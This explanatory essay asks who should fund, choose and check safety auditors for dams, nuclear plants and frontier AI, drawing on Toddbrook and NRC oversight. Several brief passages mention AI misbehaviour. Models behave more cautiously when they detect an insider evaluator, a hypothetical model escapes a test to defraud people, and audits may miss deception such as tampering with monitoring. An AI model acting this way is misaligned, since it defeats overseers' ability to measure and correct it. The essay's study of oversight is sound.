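# Who should pay for and conduct safety audits of hazardous technologies

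## Who pays, who chooses and who checks the auditor

A safety audit is an outside check on whether a dangerous structure, plant or system meets a stated standard. Dams, nuclear reactors, aircraft and chemical works all undergo such checks, and in the past few years small research groups have begun to do something similar for advanced AI systems. The arrangements for conducting and paying for audits vary widely. An owner may hire a private engineer, a government may send an inspector with the legal power to enter, or an insurer may send its own expert before it agrees to cover the plant. People have long disagreed about which of these arrangements produces reports that those living near the hazard can rely on, and the development of AI has revived the dispute.

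Six AI companies (SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic) are due to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026 under a voluntary accord with the White House, as Stan reported in *AI labs agree to hire external safety auditors by 31 December* (2026). The accord does not specify who should choose or pay the auditors. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objected that it also does not define a qualified auditor or independence, so two companies could meet the same commitment with assessments of very different rigour. Desai has a commercial interest in the matter because he runs a firm that sells such assessments. But Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist without that interest, also asked who was paying the evaluators, in CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Unless someone decides otherwise, each company will choose its own auditor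 and agree the terms in private.

### Inspection, evaluation, audit and certification

People use these words loosely, but the differences affect what a report can prove. An inspection is a direct look at the thing being checked. For example, a dam inspector walks along the top of the dam, reads the gauges that measure water pressure inside it and looks for seepage at the foot.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses "evaluation" to mean any activity that measures or analyses the properties of an AI system or of the organisation that runs it. A test of whether a model can break into a computer network is an evaluation, and it may produce a number without anyone deciding whether that number is acceptable.

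Brundage and colleagues define an audit as a systematic review by a qualified party of an organisation's records, activities, technology and claims, done to assure others that the claims are accurate or that the organisation meets the relevant standards. A third-party audit is done by an organisation that is neither the audited firm nor its customer, and it ends with a judgement on whether a stated standard has been met. Formal certification may follow, in a document with legal or commercial force declaring that, for example, a dam or an aircraft meets the standard and may continue operating.

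So far, outsiders who check AI systems have mostly run evaluations. Brundage and colleagues found that assessors use different threat models and scoring rules, and often don't state where the line between passing and failing lies. An auditor that a company hires today can therefore measure a good deal, but will find few agreed standards for judging the results.

### Why the owner's own word is not enough

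A customer who doubts a ladder's safety can test it or buy another, but a family living below a dam is not the owner's customer and has no such choice. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) places advanced AI in the same class because its developers may do severe and unpredictable harm to "unconsenting third parties". Economists call such harm a negative externality. A dam's owner keeps all the money saved by skipping a repair but bears only part of the damage if the dam fails as a result. If a collapse would do $1 billion of harm and the owner is worth $100 million, the owner can lose at most a tenth of that amount. Even an honest, well-informed owner in that position has reason to spend less on safety than the neighbours would want.

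Owners are not always well informed, either. Brundage and colleagues argue that AI developers cannot fully foresee how their systems will affect people outside the company, and that close-knit teams tend to dismiss their own doubts. Commercial deadlines make this worse by putting pressure on safety staff to narrow the scope of a test or sign off early. Outside testers, such as the British and American government institutes that test AI models before release, have found safety problems that the developers then fixed.

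Some of the firm's evidence would be dangerous to publish, such as the exact steps for getting round a safeguard, and much of the rest means little to a reader without training. The neighbours therefore need an expert to examine the confidential evidence on their behalf and report truthfully on it, but they must then decide whether to believe the expert.

### Four separate choices

Whether they should believe the expert depends on four choices, which public debate often runs together under the single word "independence".

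Brundage and colleagues report that AI assessors are currently funded by a mix of charitable grants and payments from developers. They list other possible payers: insurers, regulator-administered funds, business customers in high-stakes sectors, and an industry-wide levy. They recommend none of these because there is little evidence about how well each works. Charitable funding is not necessarily neutral. Bak-Coleman (2026) points out in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* that many members of the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of twelve assessment groups, developed with donations from the effective altruism movement, whose donors have long been concerned with catastrophic risks from AI. Bak-Coleman also notes that people move between these groups, their funders and the AI companies.

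**Who chooses the auditor.** Stein and colleagues sort auditors into the developer's own staff, outsiders whom the developer selects or pays, and outsiders independent of the developer, such as public bodies. The middle category combines selection and payment, but a firm can pay a regulator's fee without choosing the auditor, or choose which charity-funded group gets access without paying it. Some evaluators worry about keeping their access as much as about fees. In Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026), Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator who worked on the state's new laws on AI auditors, repeated what evaluators had told her: "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in".

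**Who sees the findings and may publish them.** A damning report protects nobody if the owner keeps it secret. AI developers and evaluators almost always decide who can see and publish findings case by case, in confidential contracts, and Brundage and colleagues note that regulators and the public rarely see the terms. The Financial Express opinion column *Question mark over AI giants’ audits* compares this to a drug company that funds a trial, picks the investigators, decides which results to release and then calls the process independent. Some secrecy is legitimate, and the column suggests that a reviewer with security expertise could decide what to withhold, as long as the auditor's conclusion and the reasons for each deletion stay on the record.

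A licensing body can examine an auditor's qualifications, and a court can examine an auditor's conduct after an accident. A more direct method is the back-check, in which someone else re-inspects a sample of sites and compares the results with the auditor's reports. For AI, Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw accreditation. They model it on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects and disciplines the firms that audit American listed companies.

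Five common arrangements combine these choices as follows.

| Arrangement | Who pays | Who chooses the auditor | Who sees and may publish the findings | Who checks the auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Client-paid auditor | The audited firm | The audited firm | The firm; the contract governs publication | A professional or licensing body, if one exists; courts after an accident |
| Fee-funded government inspector | The industry, through compulsory fees | A public agency | The agency, within disclosure and secrecy laws | Legislature, courts, public audit offices |
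| Tax-funded government inspector | Taxpayers | A public agency | The agency, within disclosure and secrecy laws | Legislature, courts, public audit offices |
| Assigned auditor, paid from a pooled fund | Many firms, through a body that none of them controls | A regulator, the fund or a lottery | The firm and the assigning body; the fund's rules govern publication | The fund or the regulator, through back-checks |
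| Insurer | The audited firm, through its premium | The insurer, though the firm usually picks the insurer | The insurer and the firm, usually in private | Reinsurers and insurance regulators; the insurer also bears losses from its own mistakes |

Actual regimes combine these arrangements. For instance, a government may license the auditors that firms hire, or accept an insurer's certificate in place of its own inspection. Fee-funded inspection weakens the argument that industry money always corrupts, because firms may pay an inspector's entire salary and still have no power to dismiss the inspector.

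### A simple incentive model

Who chooses and checks the auditor can matter more than who pays, as a simple calculation shows. An auditor who cares only about money and finds that a system fails its standard can either report the failure or issue a false pass.

An honest report puts the client at risk. Let V be the value to the auditor of keeping that client, meaning all the future profit from the relationship, and let p be the added chance of losing the client after a bad report. The expected cost of honesty is then p times V. A false pass carries a different risk. Let d be the chance that someone exposes it, and L the auditor's loss if that happens, through damages, fines, a revoked licence and the departure of other clients. The expected cost of lying is d times L. The auditor passes the failing system when

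pV > dL

Suppose a client is worth $10 million to its auditor (V), and a bad report raises the chance of losing that client by 50 percentage points (p = 0.5). A false pass has a 2% chance of being discovered (d = 0.02), and discovery would cost the auditor $50 million (L). The expected cost is then $5 million for an honest bad report and $1 million for a false pass, so the auditor signs the certificate.

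If a lottery decides who audits the firm next year, a bad report today cannot lose the auditor any business, so p falls to zero. Lying then gains the auditor nothing and still costs it an expected $1 million. This holds only if the firm cannot veto the draw or cut the fee of an auditor it dislikes.

Back-checks raise d, the chance of exposure. If d rises from 0.02 to 0.2, the expected cost of lying becomes $10 million, twice the cost of honesty, even though the firm still picks and pays its auditor. Repeating one inspection in five would be enough, provided that the second inspector reliably notices what the first one hid. With these numbers, lying and honesty cost the same at d = 0.1. Without back-checks, exposure depends largely on accidents. That is a weak deterrent when disasters are rare, because a defective dam can stand for decades while its false certificate looks correct.

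Liability law could raise L by making auditors pay more of the damage after a false pass. But with d still at 0.02, L would have to exceed $250 million before honesty cost an auditor less than a false pass, and an auditor cannot lose more than it owns. Brundage and colleagues put the staff of METR, one of the best-known AI evaluators, at roughly 21 to 50 people. An organisation of that size would struggle to pay such a sum without insurance.

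V stands for whatever the auditor hopes to keep getting from the firm, and the inequality has no term for who pays. For a commercial auditor, V is mostly fees, but for a grant-funded research group it may be access to the next model, in which case p and V can both be large even though the firm has never paid the group anything.

### What the model leaves out

Auditors do not care only about money. Many engineers would refuse to sign a false certificate at any price, out of professional pride or conscience, and for them the inequality predicts too much lying. But personal ties can make auditors more lenient. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that auditors who get a desk and join the staff for Friday drinks find it hard to criticise people who have almost become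 friends. This would also apply to a government inspector or an assigned auditor who stayed long enough.

The model also assumes that the auditor knows the system is failing. An honest auditor can misread a gauge or trust a bad calculation, whatever the values of p, d and L. The model leaves out the effort of inspecting, too. An assigned auditor with no client to lose has no reason to lie, but may have little reason to search hard either. Back-checks help with this but a lottery does not, because a second inspection can expose carelessness as well as fraud.

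The shortage of skilled auditors is a separate problem from funding. Chiodo argues that an audit team needs a counterpart for every role on the development team, because auditors can't check work that none of them understands. Brundage and colleagues estimated in January 2026 that organisations specialising in testing frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose systems) had only a few hundred full-time staff doing this work. A pooled fund can pay for more auditors, but they would not be trained by December.

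The same paper also found that evaluators seldom have more than a few weeks for an assessment and rarely, if ever, see a model's training data or internal workings. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests on the finished model could not have caught recent incidents that arose much earlier in development. Apollo is an evaluator and would like the fuller access it recommends, though the argument does not depend on who makes it. Even an auditor with good access may get misleading results. Krywko reported that when researchers at Transluce, a non-profit AI lab, kept the tasks the same and changed only the user's stated identity, models tended to answer more cautiously if the user appeared to work for an AI company. The effects were small on average, but an auditor whom the model can recognise as an insider may be measuring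 behaviour that ordinary users will not get.

### The four positions

People who agree that someone outside the firm should do the audit disagree about who that should be. One group would let the owner or developer hire and pay a private auditor, and would rely on professional standards, reputation and liability to keep the auditor honest. Another wants government inspectors with legal powers, funded by taxpayers or the industry. A third would have the industry pay but let a regulator, a fund or a lottery assign the auditor. The last group would require hazardous firms to carry insurance and leave inspection to the insurers, who must pay if they misjudge the risk.

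## The case for auditors hired and paid by the developer

A developer creates the risk and keeps the profit, so supporters of client-paid auditing think it should also pay for the safety check. Otherwise taxpayers would pay, including many who never use the product. Supporters also want the developer to keep legal responsibility. A dam owner who must find a competent engineer, read the report and pay for the repairs cannot claim after a collapse that a government inspector had approved the dam. A committee draft of the Virginia General Assembly's *House Bill No. 797* (2026) applied the same idea to AI. Under the draft, the state would have licensed private auditors to verify AI systems but would not have been liable for any harm those systems caused.

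The supply of skilled people is another reason to prefer private auditors. Hadfield and Clark (2023) argue in *Regulatory Markets* that governments would struggle even if they could recruit top AI engineers, because inventing new testing tools involves financial risks that public agencies are not set up to take. They want engineers who build safety tools at AI companies to leave and start auditing businesses, with investors backing several rival methods at once. Gillian Hadfield is a Johns Hopkins professor who studies AI governance, and Jack Clark co-founded Anthropic, which would be one of the regulated companies.

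Developers that spend billions on computing can easily afford to pay for audits. Brundage and colleagues loosely estimate that an audit lasting a few weeks to a few months would cost $300,000 to $600,000, and a deeper one $1 million or more. A private auditor can also start hiring as soon as a client signs, whereas an agency has to wait for its budget.

So far, though, private auditors have not outgrown public ones. Brundage and colleagues put Apollo Research at about 15 to 20 staff, and METR is not much larger. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported over 100 technical staff and £66 million in annual funding. Private firms might grow faster if the law required developers to buy audits.

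Supporters also argue that reputation gives auditors a reason to be honest. A certificate is worth buying only if customers, investors and courts believe it, and one exposed false pass can devalue every other certificate from the same auditor. The safety mark of Underwriters Laboratories, an American product-testing organisation, depends on such trust. In the incentive model, a good reputation raises L, the auditor's loss if someone exposes a false pass, but does not raise d, the chance of exposure.

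### Regulatory markets

Hadfield and Clark propose that every AI developer be required to buy the services of a private regulator licensed by the government. They argue that legislatures lack the technical knowledge to write detailed rules for AI, and that industry standards bodies lack the democratic authority to decide how much risk the public should accept. In their "regulatory market", the government chooses the result it wants, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars, and licenses several regulators that can show their methods achieve it. Developers can choose among these regulators and switch later.

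One example is the risk that someone will use an AI model to help make a biological weapon. Under this proposal, the government would set a date by which every frontier developer must have a paid contract with a licensed red-teaming company, which tries to get dangerous help out of a model. A public expert group would license companies whose tests justify high confidence that a model does not make it easier for terrorists to produce certain toxins. At first the group would have to judge for itself what "high confidence" means, then make the requirement more specific as it gained experience.

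Hadfield and Clark expect regulators to compete on cost and efficiency without cutting safety, because every regulator must achieve the result the government has set. That works only if the government can measure the result. It can compare regulators by counting their clients' car crashes, but it cannot count the attacks that good red-teaming prevented. The expert group would therefore have to judge the quality of the tests, which takes much of the technical skill that governments lack. Hadfield and Clark accept that governments would still need their own experts and a proper budget for oversight.

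The small number of frontier developers creates further problems. Hadfield and Clark suggest that a government could supervise five or ten private regulators instead of, say, 1,000 AI companies, but only a handful of companies train frontier models, so this would save little work. They also concede that competition between regulators may fail if only two or three companies develop a particular type of AI. With so few possible clients, losing one would be very costly for an auditor.

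### Private governance and Fathom's model

Dean Ball, an AI policy researcher, proposes a voluntary system in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). A government commission would license private bodies to publish safety standards, certify developers who ask for it and audit them once a year. Certified developers would get a "safe harbour" from tort lawsuits over harm that users caused by misusing their models.

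Ball compares AI to electricity and the telephone. People who lose money to telephone fraud cannot sue the phone company, and Ball thinks AI developers need similar protection because people can misuse intelligence in almost unlimited ways. Without that protection, judges and juries with no special knowledge of AI would write the first real safety standards, one lawsuit at a time. Lawsuits are also an expensive way to compensate victims, who receive only about half of the money paid out, compared with about 85% under the American scheme for vaccine injuries.

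Under the safe harbour, a developer would still be liable for its own use of a model, for example if a model escaped from an internal test and began defrauding people. Reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent developers would get no protection. Ball would also consider restricting the safe harbour to smaller incidents, such as those causing less than $500 million in property damage.

Even so, the proposal conflicts with the argument that whoever creates a risk should stay legally responsible for it. A certified developer would no longer pay for a large class of harms, so it would have less reason to want its auditor to find weaknesses that make misuse easy.

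Under Ball's proposal, if the commission revoked an auditor's licence for negligence, every developer the auditor had certified would lose the safe harbour, including those that had done nothing wrong. Developers would therefore have a reason to avoid lenient auditors. But the commission might be afraid to use this power, because it could expose several of the country's largest AI companies to lawsuits at once. Scholl points out in *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety* that governments have deliberately spared large accounting firms for fear of leaving too few of them, and AI developers might expect similar leniency.

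Fathom, a non-profit where Ball was a fellow when he wrote the paper, turned his proposal into model legislation, according to AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*. Its private auditors are called independent verification organisations (IVOs). Fathom describes a more modest legal reward than Ball's. A court might presume that a verified developer had complied with the standard until its opponent proved otherwise, or might only accept the verification as evidence. Fathom is funded by philanthropy and does not take donations from corporations, including AI companies.

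The proposals also give auditors different powers to punish. Hadfield and Clark would let governments authorise private regulators to fine their clients. Under Ball's plan, an auditor could withdraw a developer's certificate, which would also remove its safe harbour. Scholl objects that the only serious penalty available to an IVO in Fathom's model cuts off the IVO's own income. A fine would let the auditor punish a client without ending the contract, although the client could still move to another auditor in response.

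### The first laws

Connecticut has gone furthest in putting Fathom's model into law. The Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-100* (2026) creates a voluntary pilot with up to five IVOs. The section creating the pilot takes effect in October 2027, and the pilot ends in March 2031. A developer can use its verification as evidence only when a private party, not the state, sues over injury or property damage, and only for the specific risks that the state approved the IVO to check. The developer loses this benefit if it acted recklessly, misled the IVO or ignored a correction the IVO required. This protection is much weaker than Ball's safe harbour, because a court can still hold a verified developer liable.

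The Connecticut law leaves much of the work of setting safety outcomes to the IVOs, although Hadfield praised it in a Fathom press release as a working version of a system in which the government sets them. Each applicant proposes its own definition of acceptable risk, its own measurements and its own targets, and the state's Department of Consumer Protection decides whether to approve it. An organisation that hopes to sell verification to developers will therefore write the first draft of the standard they have to meet. The department could insist on strict targets, but the law gives it no dedicated budget for the experts it would need to judge them.

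Other states have moved more cautiously. California's SB 813 would have protected verified developers from tort lawsuits. The AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio signed a letter supporting it, according to Fathom's *Prominent AI Scholars Back Private Governance Model in California*. The bill failed in the 2026 session, according to AI Frontiers. In September 2026 the governor instead signed a law on standards for IVOs and another creating a registry of evaluators, Jefferson Public Radio reported. Virginia set aside its licensing scheme and ordered a study of the idea (Fathom, 2026). In Congress, the proposed FRONTIER Act would require the largest developers to hire licensed IVOs.

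### Safeguards for client-paid auditors

None of these plans stops a developer from choosing an auditor it expects to be lenient. Brundage and colleagues, who want a large private auditing industry, propose several rules to limit this danger. An auditor's fee should never depend on its findings, and no single client should provide too much of its income. Other kinds of auditing often cap each client's share at 10% or 15% of annual fees. Brundage and colleagues doubt that frontier AI auditors could meet such a limit, because they have so few potential clients. An auditor would need at least seven equal clients to keep each below 15%, and only six companies have joined the White House accord. It could meet the limit by also working for smaller AI companies or selling other services, as long as it did not advise the companies it audits.

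Brundage and colleagues would forbid the lead auditor to own shares directly in the audited company, but would let other members of the team own shares if they disclosed them. Many of the people who understand frontier AI own shares in the companies that build it, so a complete ban might leave too few auditors. Someone who had recently left an AI company could carry out a narrow technical task but could not lead the audit. Lead auditors might also have to sign their findings personally, which has improved results in financial auditing.

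Brundage and colleagues want auditors to publish their financial ties to the companies they audit, which would help outsiders judge how independent an audit was. They also want standard contracts, so that a company cannot shop around for the auditor who accepts the weakest terms.

They also propose four "AI Assurance Levels" to show how much confidence an audit deserves:

| Level | What the auditor does | What the audit can miss |
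|---|---|---|
| 1 | Tests one system for a few weeks or months and largely trusts what the company says | Any deliberate concealment, and dangerous abilities that are hard to bring out |
| 2 | Spends months checking internal records, interviewing staff and confirming that the tested model is the one in use | Sophisticated fraud, and problems outside the sample |
| 3 | Monitors the whole company for years with full access to its models | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring equipment |
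| 4 | Checks continuously for cheating, to the standard of an arms-control treaty | Entirely new methods of evasion |

Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 for all frontier AI and level 2 soon for the most advanced developers. In January 2026 they judged that levels 3 and 4 were not yet feasible. They say that from level 3 upwards, someone other than the audited company must pay the auditor. They therefore accept client payment only for audits that assume the client is not actively trying to deceive the auditor. Even for these audits they would prefer another source of money, and they called for progress towards one by the end of 2026.

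### Dam inspectors hired by the owner

Supporters of client payment can point to dams, where it has long been normal practice. Kansas, Wisconsin and Oklahoma require dam owners to arrange inspections by professional engineers. U.S. federal rules for hydropower dams give the government more control over the choice of inspector. The dam's operator hires independent experts, subject to the federal regulator's approval.

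In Britain, the government appoints qualified engineers to official panels, and the owner of a large reservoir must hire an inspecting engineer from the appropriate panel. Natural Resources Wales' *Understand your reservoir inspection report* explains that an owner who disputes the findings can ask another panel engineer to act as referee. When the inspector requires safety work, a panel engineer must certify that the owner has completed it, and this can be the same engineer who carried out the inspection.

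In the incentive model, the panel raises L, because an engineer who lost the government's approval could no longer do this work for any owner. It has less effect on p, the added chance of losing a client after a bad report, since a displeased owner can choose a different panel member next time.

A near-disaster in 2019 tested the British system. Toddbrook reservoir stands above the town of Whaley Bridge in Derbyshire. After heavy rain, part of the concrete channel that carries floodwater away from the dam (the spillway) collapsed during the night of 31 July. The dam held, but about 1,500 people had to leave their homes while engineers made it safe, according to a ministerial statement in the UK Parliament's *Independent Reservoir Review Report* (2020).

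The fault had probably been developing for a long time. According to the Canal & River Trust, the charity responsible for the reservoir, the ground beneath the concrete had settled and left a gap. Water flowed through the gap and could wash away the material supporting the slab. Over the years, people had seen discoloured water spurt up through the joints. When the flood arrived, the slabs moved and the water carried away a large amount of material.

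Government-approved engineers had inspected the reservoir repeatedly. The Canal & River Trust's *Toddbrook independent inquiry reports* (2020) says that in the spillway's 50-year history, none of them questioned its design until the latest inspection report, which the trust received only three months before the collapse. The trust has an interest in showing that it relied on expert advice. But its account also says that, for at least two decades, the inspecting engineers had all been supplied under contract by one firm, Mott MacDonald.

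Such a long relationship could have made the engineers reluctant to upset their client, but the trust's account contains no evidence that they softened a report to keep the contract. They may have overlooked the fault or relied too heavily on earlier inspections. In either case, an engineer from another firm might have helped, regardless of who was paying.

The government asked David Balmforth, an engineering professor, to investigate. The UK Government's *Toddbrook reservoir incident (2019)* records that it accepted all 22 of his recommendations. Balmforth then reviewed the wider system of reservoir safety. A minister's summary to the UK Parliament said that the panel system produced competent engineers but that its organisation was fragmented. Some inspection reports were unclear to the owners who had to act on them, which may have delayed repairs. Balmforth also found that the Environment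 Agency, which regulates reservoir safety in England, had little opportunity to check the quality of the process. Britain therefore controlled who could inspect dams much more carefully than it checked the quality of the inspections.

People often judge dam safety by the number of deaths. No one died at Toddbrook, even though its inspectors had long missed a serious fault, so Britain's safety record is weak evidence about the quality of its inspections. It is even weaker evidence about the effects of having owners pay for them.

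Balmforth's findings offer some support for the panel, since he linked the engineers' competence to the way the government appoints them to it. They offer no similar support for owner payment, which funds the work but does not make an engineer more skilled or more honest. Testing whether owner payment does any harm would require comparing the reports of similar engineers when the owner chose and paid them and when someone else did. British practice offers no such comparison, because the owner always chooses the engineer.

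The British example shows that a country can make owners pay for inspections and still have competent inspectors if the government controls who may do the work. AI would be a harder case because, unlike dam engineering, it has no long-established practice against which a government could judge auditors.

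## The case for government inspectors

A British reservoir owner must hire an engineer from a government list but chooses which one. Supporters of government inspection would have the government send a public employee instead. In the incentive model, p is then close to zero, because the inspector cannot lose a client over an unfavorable report. An owner who dislikes the findings can appeal to the agency or complain to a politician, but cannot hire someone more lenient next year.

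Public inspectors also have powers that few private contracts grant. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses America's civilian reactors, can inspect a nuclear plant without the owner's consent and order it to shut down. In 1987 it closed the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania after learning that operators had slept on duty in the control room. A client-paid auditor who discovered the same thing could refuse to certify the plant, but only the owner or the government could shut it down.

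Some evidence is too sensitive for an ordinary contractor to see, such as a nuclear plant's weak points against armed attack or the results of testing whether an AI model can help someone build a weapon. Government staff can hold the security clearances needed to examine it. Private auditors can examine it too, but only if the government gives them clearance.

### State dam inspectors

Washington State sends its own engineers every five years to inspect each dam whose failure could kill people, according to the Washington State Department of Ecology's *Inspections*. The engineers review the design and construction records, assess whether the dam could withstand floods and earthquakes, and check the owner's maintenance and emergency plan. They then write a report listing any repairs needed. Owners must also inspect their dams themselves every year and send the state a checklist.

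How often the engineers inspect dams depends on the state budget. They inspected dams in the "significant hazard" class, one step below the most dangerous, only every ten years until the legislature's 2009 budget required inspections every five years. The department has found hundreds of dams missing from its inventory, and inspects them as staff and money allow. California also uses state engineers, but dam owners pay for them through annual fees while the state chooses the inspector.

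### How the United States inspects nuclear plants

American nuclear plants work under the same arrangement on a much larger scale. At least two Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) employees, called resident inspectors, work permanently at every operating plant. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC's First-line Nuclear Defenders* traces the practice to a trial program in 1974. The NRC adopted it in 1977 and expanded it faster after the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. By 1981 every operating plant had a resident inspector.

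NRC inspectors check, for example, that valves close, pumps run and backup equipment can supply power in an emergency. Specialists from the NRC's regional offices visit to examine subjects such as engineering, radiation protection and security. These routine checks form the "baseline" programme, which every plant receives however well it performs. Before the cuts of 2026 the programme took 2,012 hours a year at each site, according to *Commissioner Crowell’s Comments on SECY-26-0014*.

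When an inspector finds that a plant has fallen short, the NRC first decides whether the problem is more than minor. The plant must fix minor problems through its own repair system, and inspection reports usually omit them. The NRC gives each larger problem a colour based on its safety significance: Green for very low, White for low to moderate, Yellow for substantial and Red for high. The vast majority are Green. The NRC uses the same colours to rate the statistics that plants report on their own performance, such as the number of unplanned shutdowns.

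A plant's colours then determine its level of oversight, according to a table called the Action Matrix. Plants in Column 1 get only the baseline programme. Those in later columns face follow-up inspections and meetings with senior officials, and a plant in Column 5 is not allowed to operate. In 2022, 87 of the 93 reactors were in Column 1, according to GlobalSpec's *Annual performance rankings released for US nuclear power plants*. The other six had one or two problems of low safety significance to resolve.

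Small problems can lead inspectors to large ones. The Pilgrim plant in Massachusetts entered Column 4 in 2015 because of three White findings, with no Yellow or Red ones. According to a 2019 article in Nuclear Plant Journal, the closer inspection that followed uncovered major problems.

The plants pay for most of this. Federal law requires the NRC to recover nearly all of its budget from fees, apart from certain excluded activities. In *Fee Schedules; Fee Recovery for Fiscal Year 2026* (2026), the NRC budgeted $971.5 million and planned to collect $818.8 million, about 84%, in fees. Each of the 95 operating reactors owes an annual fee of $5.55 million. The NRC also charges $337 an hour for work on a particular plant, including inspections, so 2,012 hours of this work would cost a site about $680,000.

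Compulsory fees protect inspectors from pressure by the plants they inspect. A plant that receives a Red finding owes the same annual fee as one that receives none, and it cannot pick another inspector or have the present one removed for finding too much. But the fees don't protect the inspection budget from politicians sympathetic to the industry. Congress decides how large the agency is, and the industry pays less if the agency shrinks. At a Senate hearing in May 2026, Senator Shelley Moore Capito welcomed a smaller proposed budget partly because it would lower the industry's costs, according to EIN Presswire's *Chairman Capito Asks NRC Commissioners About ADVANCE Act Implementation and Increased Efficiency*.

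### What changed in 2025 and 2026

In May 2025 President Trump ordered an overhaul of the NRC to speed up reactor construction. His order called for decisions within 18 months on new reactors and 12 months on licence renewals, according to Power Magazine's *NRC Launches Major Reorganization as Licensing Deadlines and Reform Workload Intensify* (2026). The 2026 fee rule supports these deadlines by capping what the NRC may charge for a licensing review. Once a review reaches its cap, the agency cannot bill the applicant for more hours, which gives it a financial reason to finish. The caps cover work that companies request, so they do not apply to routine inspections.

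Separately, the NRC has cut the inspections. In 2025 it told inspectors to complete the minimum number of checks in each procedure instead of aiming for somewhat more, as they had before. In March 2026 the commissioners approved deeper cuts, though the two resident inspectors will stay. NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process* puts the total reduction in baseline hours at 38%, which would leave about 1,250 hours if the starting point was 2,012 hours.

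Specialist inspections are cut the most. Morgan Lewis, a law firm that advises the industry, reports in *Continuing Its Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight Process* (2026) that NRC staff proposed cutting engineering inspections from 280 hours a year to 175. At the chairman's urging, the commissioners went further and required the new inspection only once every three years. Commissioner Crowell had supported the staff's proposal but wanted the inspection to stay annual until the NRC had reviewed its effects.

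Plant owners will also take over part of the security testing, in which a mock attack force tries to get past the plant's guards. The NRC will stop leading these drills by 2028, and owners will then run them while the NRC observes, according to Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026).

The NRC has weakened the effect of White findings, too. Several of them together no longer move a plant from Column 2 to Column 3, and a White problem that the plant discovers itself no longer counts in the Action Matrix. The NRC hopes this will encourage plants to look for their own faults. But a plant with Pilgrim's record might now avoid the closer inspection that exposed Pilgrim's major problems.

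The NRC defends the cuts by pointing to a long improvement in plant safety. Nilsen (2026) reported in *Trump has undermined the agency* that Jeremy Groom, a senior NRC official, told staff that inspections of security, radiation protection and emergency planning produce few findings because the plants now manage these areas well. That may be true, but inspections would also produce few findings if plants kept up their standards because they expected an inspector. While inspection stays constant, it is impossible to tell from the record which explanation is right. An NRC employee told Nilsen that inspectors had found significant problems that the plants had missed, but the employee did not expect the cuts to cause a major accident. Crowell asked for reviews to find out whether the changes do harm.

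Political control over the NRC has also grown. The White House budget office can now review and approve reactor safety rules. On 29 June 2026, the Supreme Court ruled in Trump v. Slaughter that a president may dismiss the heads of independent agencies without giving a reason. The ruling extends to the NRC's commissioners, according to the National Law Review's *Supreme Court Rules That Independent Agency Commissioners Can Be Terminated* (2026). KPCW's *Supreme Court takes sledgehammer to much of federal government's regulatory structure* (2026) reported that the decision might also expose lower-level experts to dismissal, but the court left that question open.

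Although a plant owner still cannot fire an NRC inspector, a president who wants more nuclear power can fire the commissioners who decide how much inspection takes place. Even before the court ruled, former NRC chair Allison Macfarlane told Nilsen that the United States no longer had an independent nuclear regulator. The claim that government inspectors have nobody to please is therefore weaker than it was in 2024, although none of this shows that any inspector has softened a report.

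The public can at least see much of what happened. The NRC published the size of the cuts and Crowell's objections to some of them. In September 2026 a letter from two senior Democrats in Congress, posted on the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) website, demanded the agency's safety analyses and any internal dissents. If an AI company halved the hours in a private audit contract, outsiders might never find out. But this openness may decrease, because the commissioners have decided that staff can usually change the inspection programme themselves in future. Morgan Lewis notes that staff may announce such changes in internal notes that the NRC does not always release.

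### An agency that also promotes the industry

A government may want a technology to succeed as much as its owners do. In 1954 Congress made the Atomic Energy Commission responsible for both promoting nuclear power and keeping it safe. Congress came to see this as a conflict of interest, and in 1974 it split the commission. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over safety regulation, and a separate agency, later absorbed into the Department of Energy, took over research and development.

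Devanney, an engineer who favours cheap nuclear power, thinks the split was a mistake. He argues that an agency responsible only for safety gets no credit for the electricity a reactor would produce, and no blame for the harm done by the coal plant that runs in its place. It can therefore keep demanding more safety until nobody can afford to build. Devanney recalls an Indonesian regulator who said coal's problems were not his concern. Devanney would prefer a market in which operators had to compensate people for harm, but if a government agency must decide, he wants it to be responsible for the power supply as well as safety.

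Devanney's evidence comes from countries that built reactors quickly while one part of government both promoted and regulated them. The American plants of the late 1960s produced some of the cheapest electricity ever generated, and he says they harmed no member of the public. France's safety regulator was part of the industry ministry while the country built its nuclear fleet. Japan's was part of the ministry responsible for energy supply, and Japan built about 60 reactors in an average of under four years each.

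Japan is also the strongest evidence against him. Nilsen reported that Japanese courts blamed the 2011 Fukushima meltdown on collusion between the government and the plant's owner. The regulator had in effect let the company inspect itself. A cheap, fast building programme can look successful for decades before a rare disaster reveals its faults.

Devanney's argument is much stronger for setting a safety standard than for checking whether a plant meets it. Whoever decides how much safety is worth paying for should consider the harm from other sources of power, but an inspector who finds a cracked pipe has no reason to compare the plant with coal power. A government could have one body weigh costs and benefits when writing the rules and a separate body inspect the plants.

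Even a separate safety agency can neglect inspection if it spends too much effort on approving new plants. Crowell points out that investigators identified this as an underlying cause of the Three Mile Island accident, which happened only five years after the split. He sees a similar danger now that reactor companies are again seeking many new licences. In 2026, the NRC reorganised to bring its licensing and inspection teams together, with the stated aim of speeding up the safe deployment of nuclear technology.

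### Which AI audits belong to government

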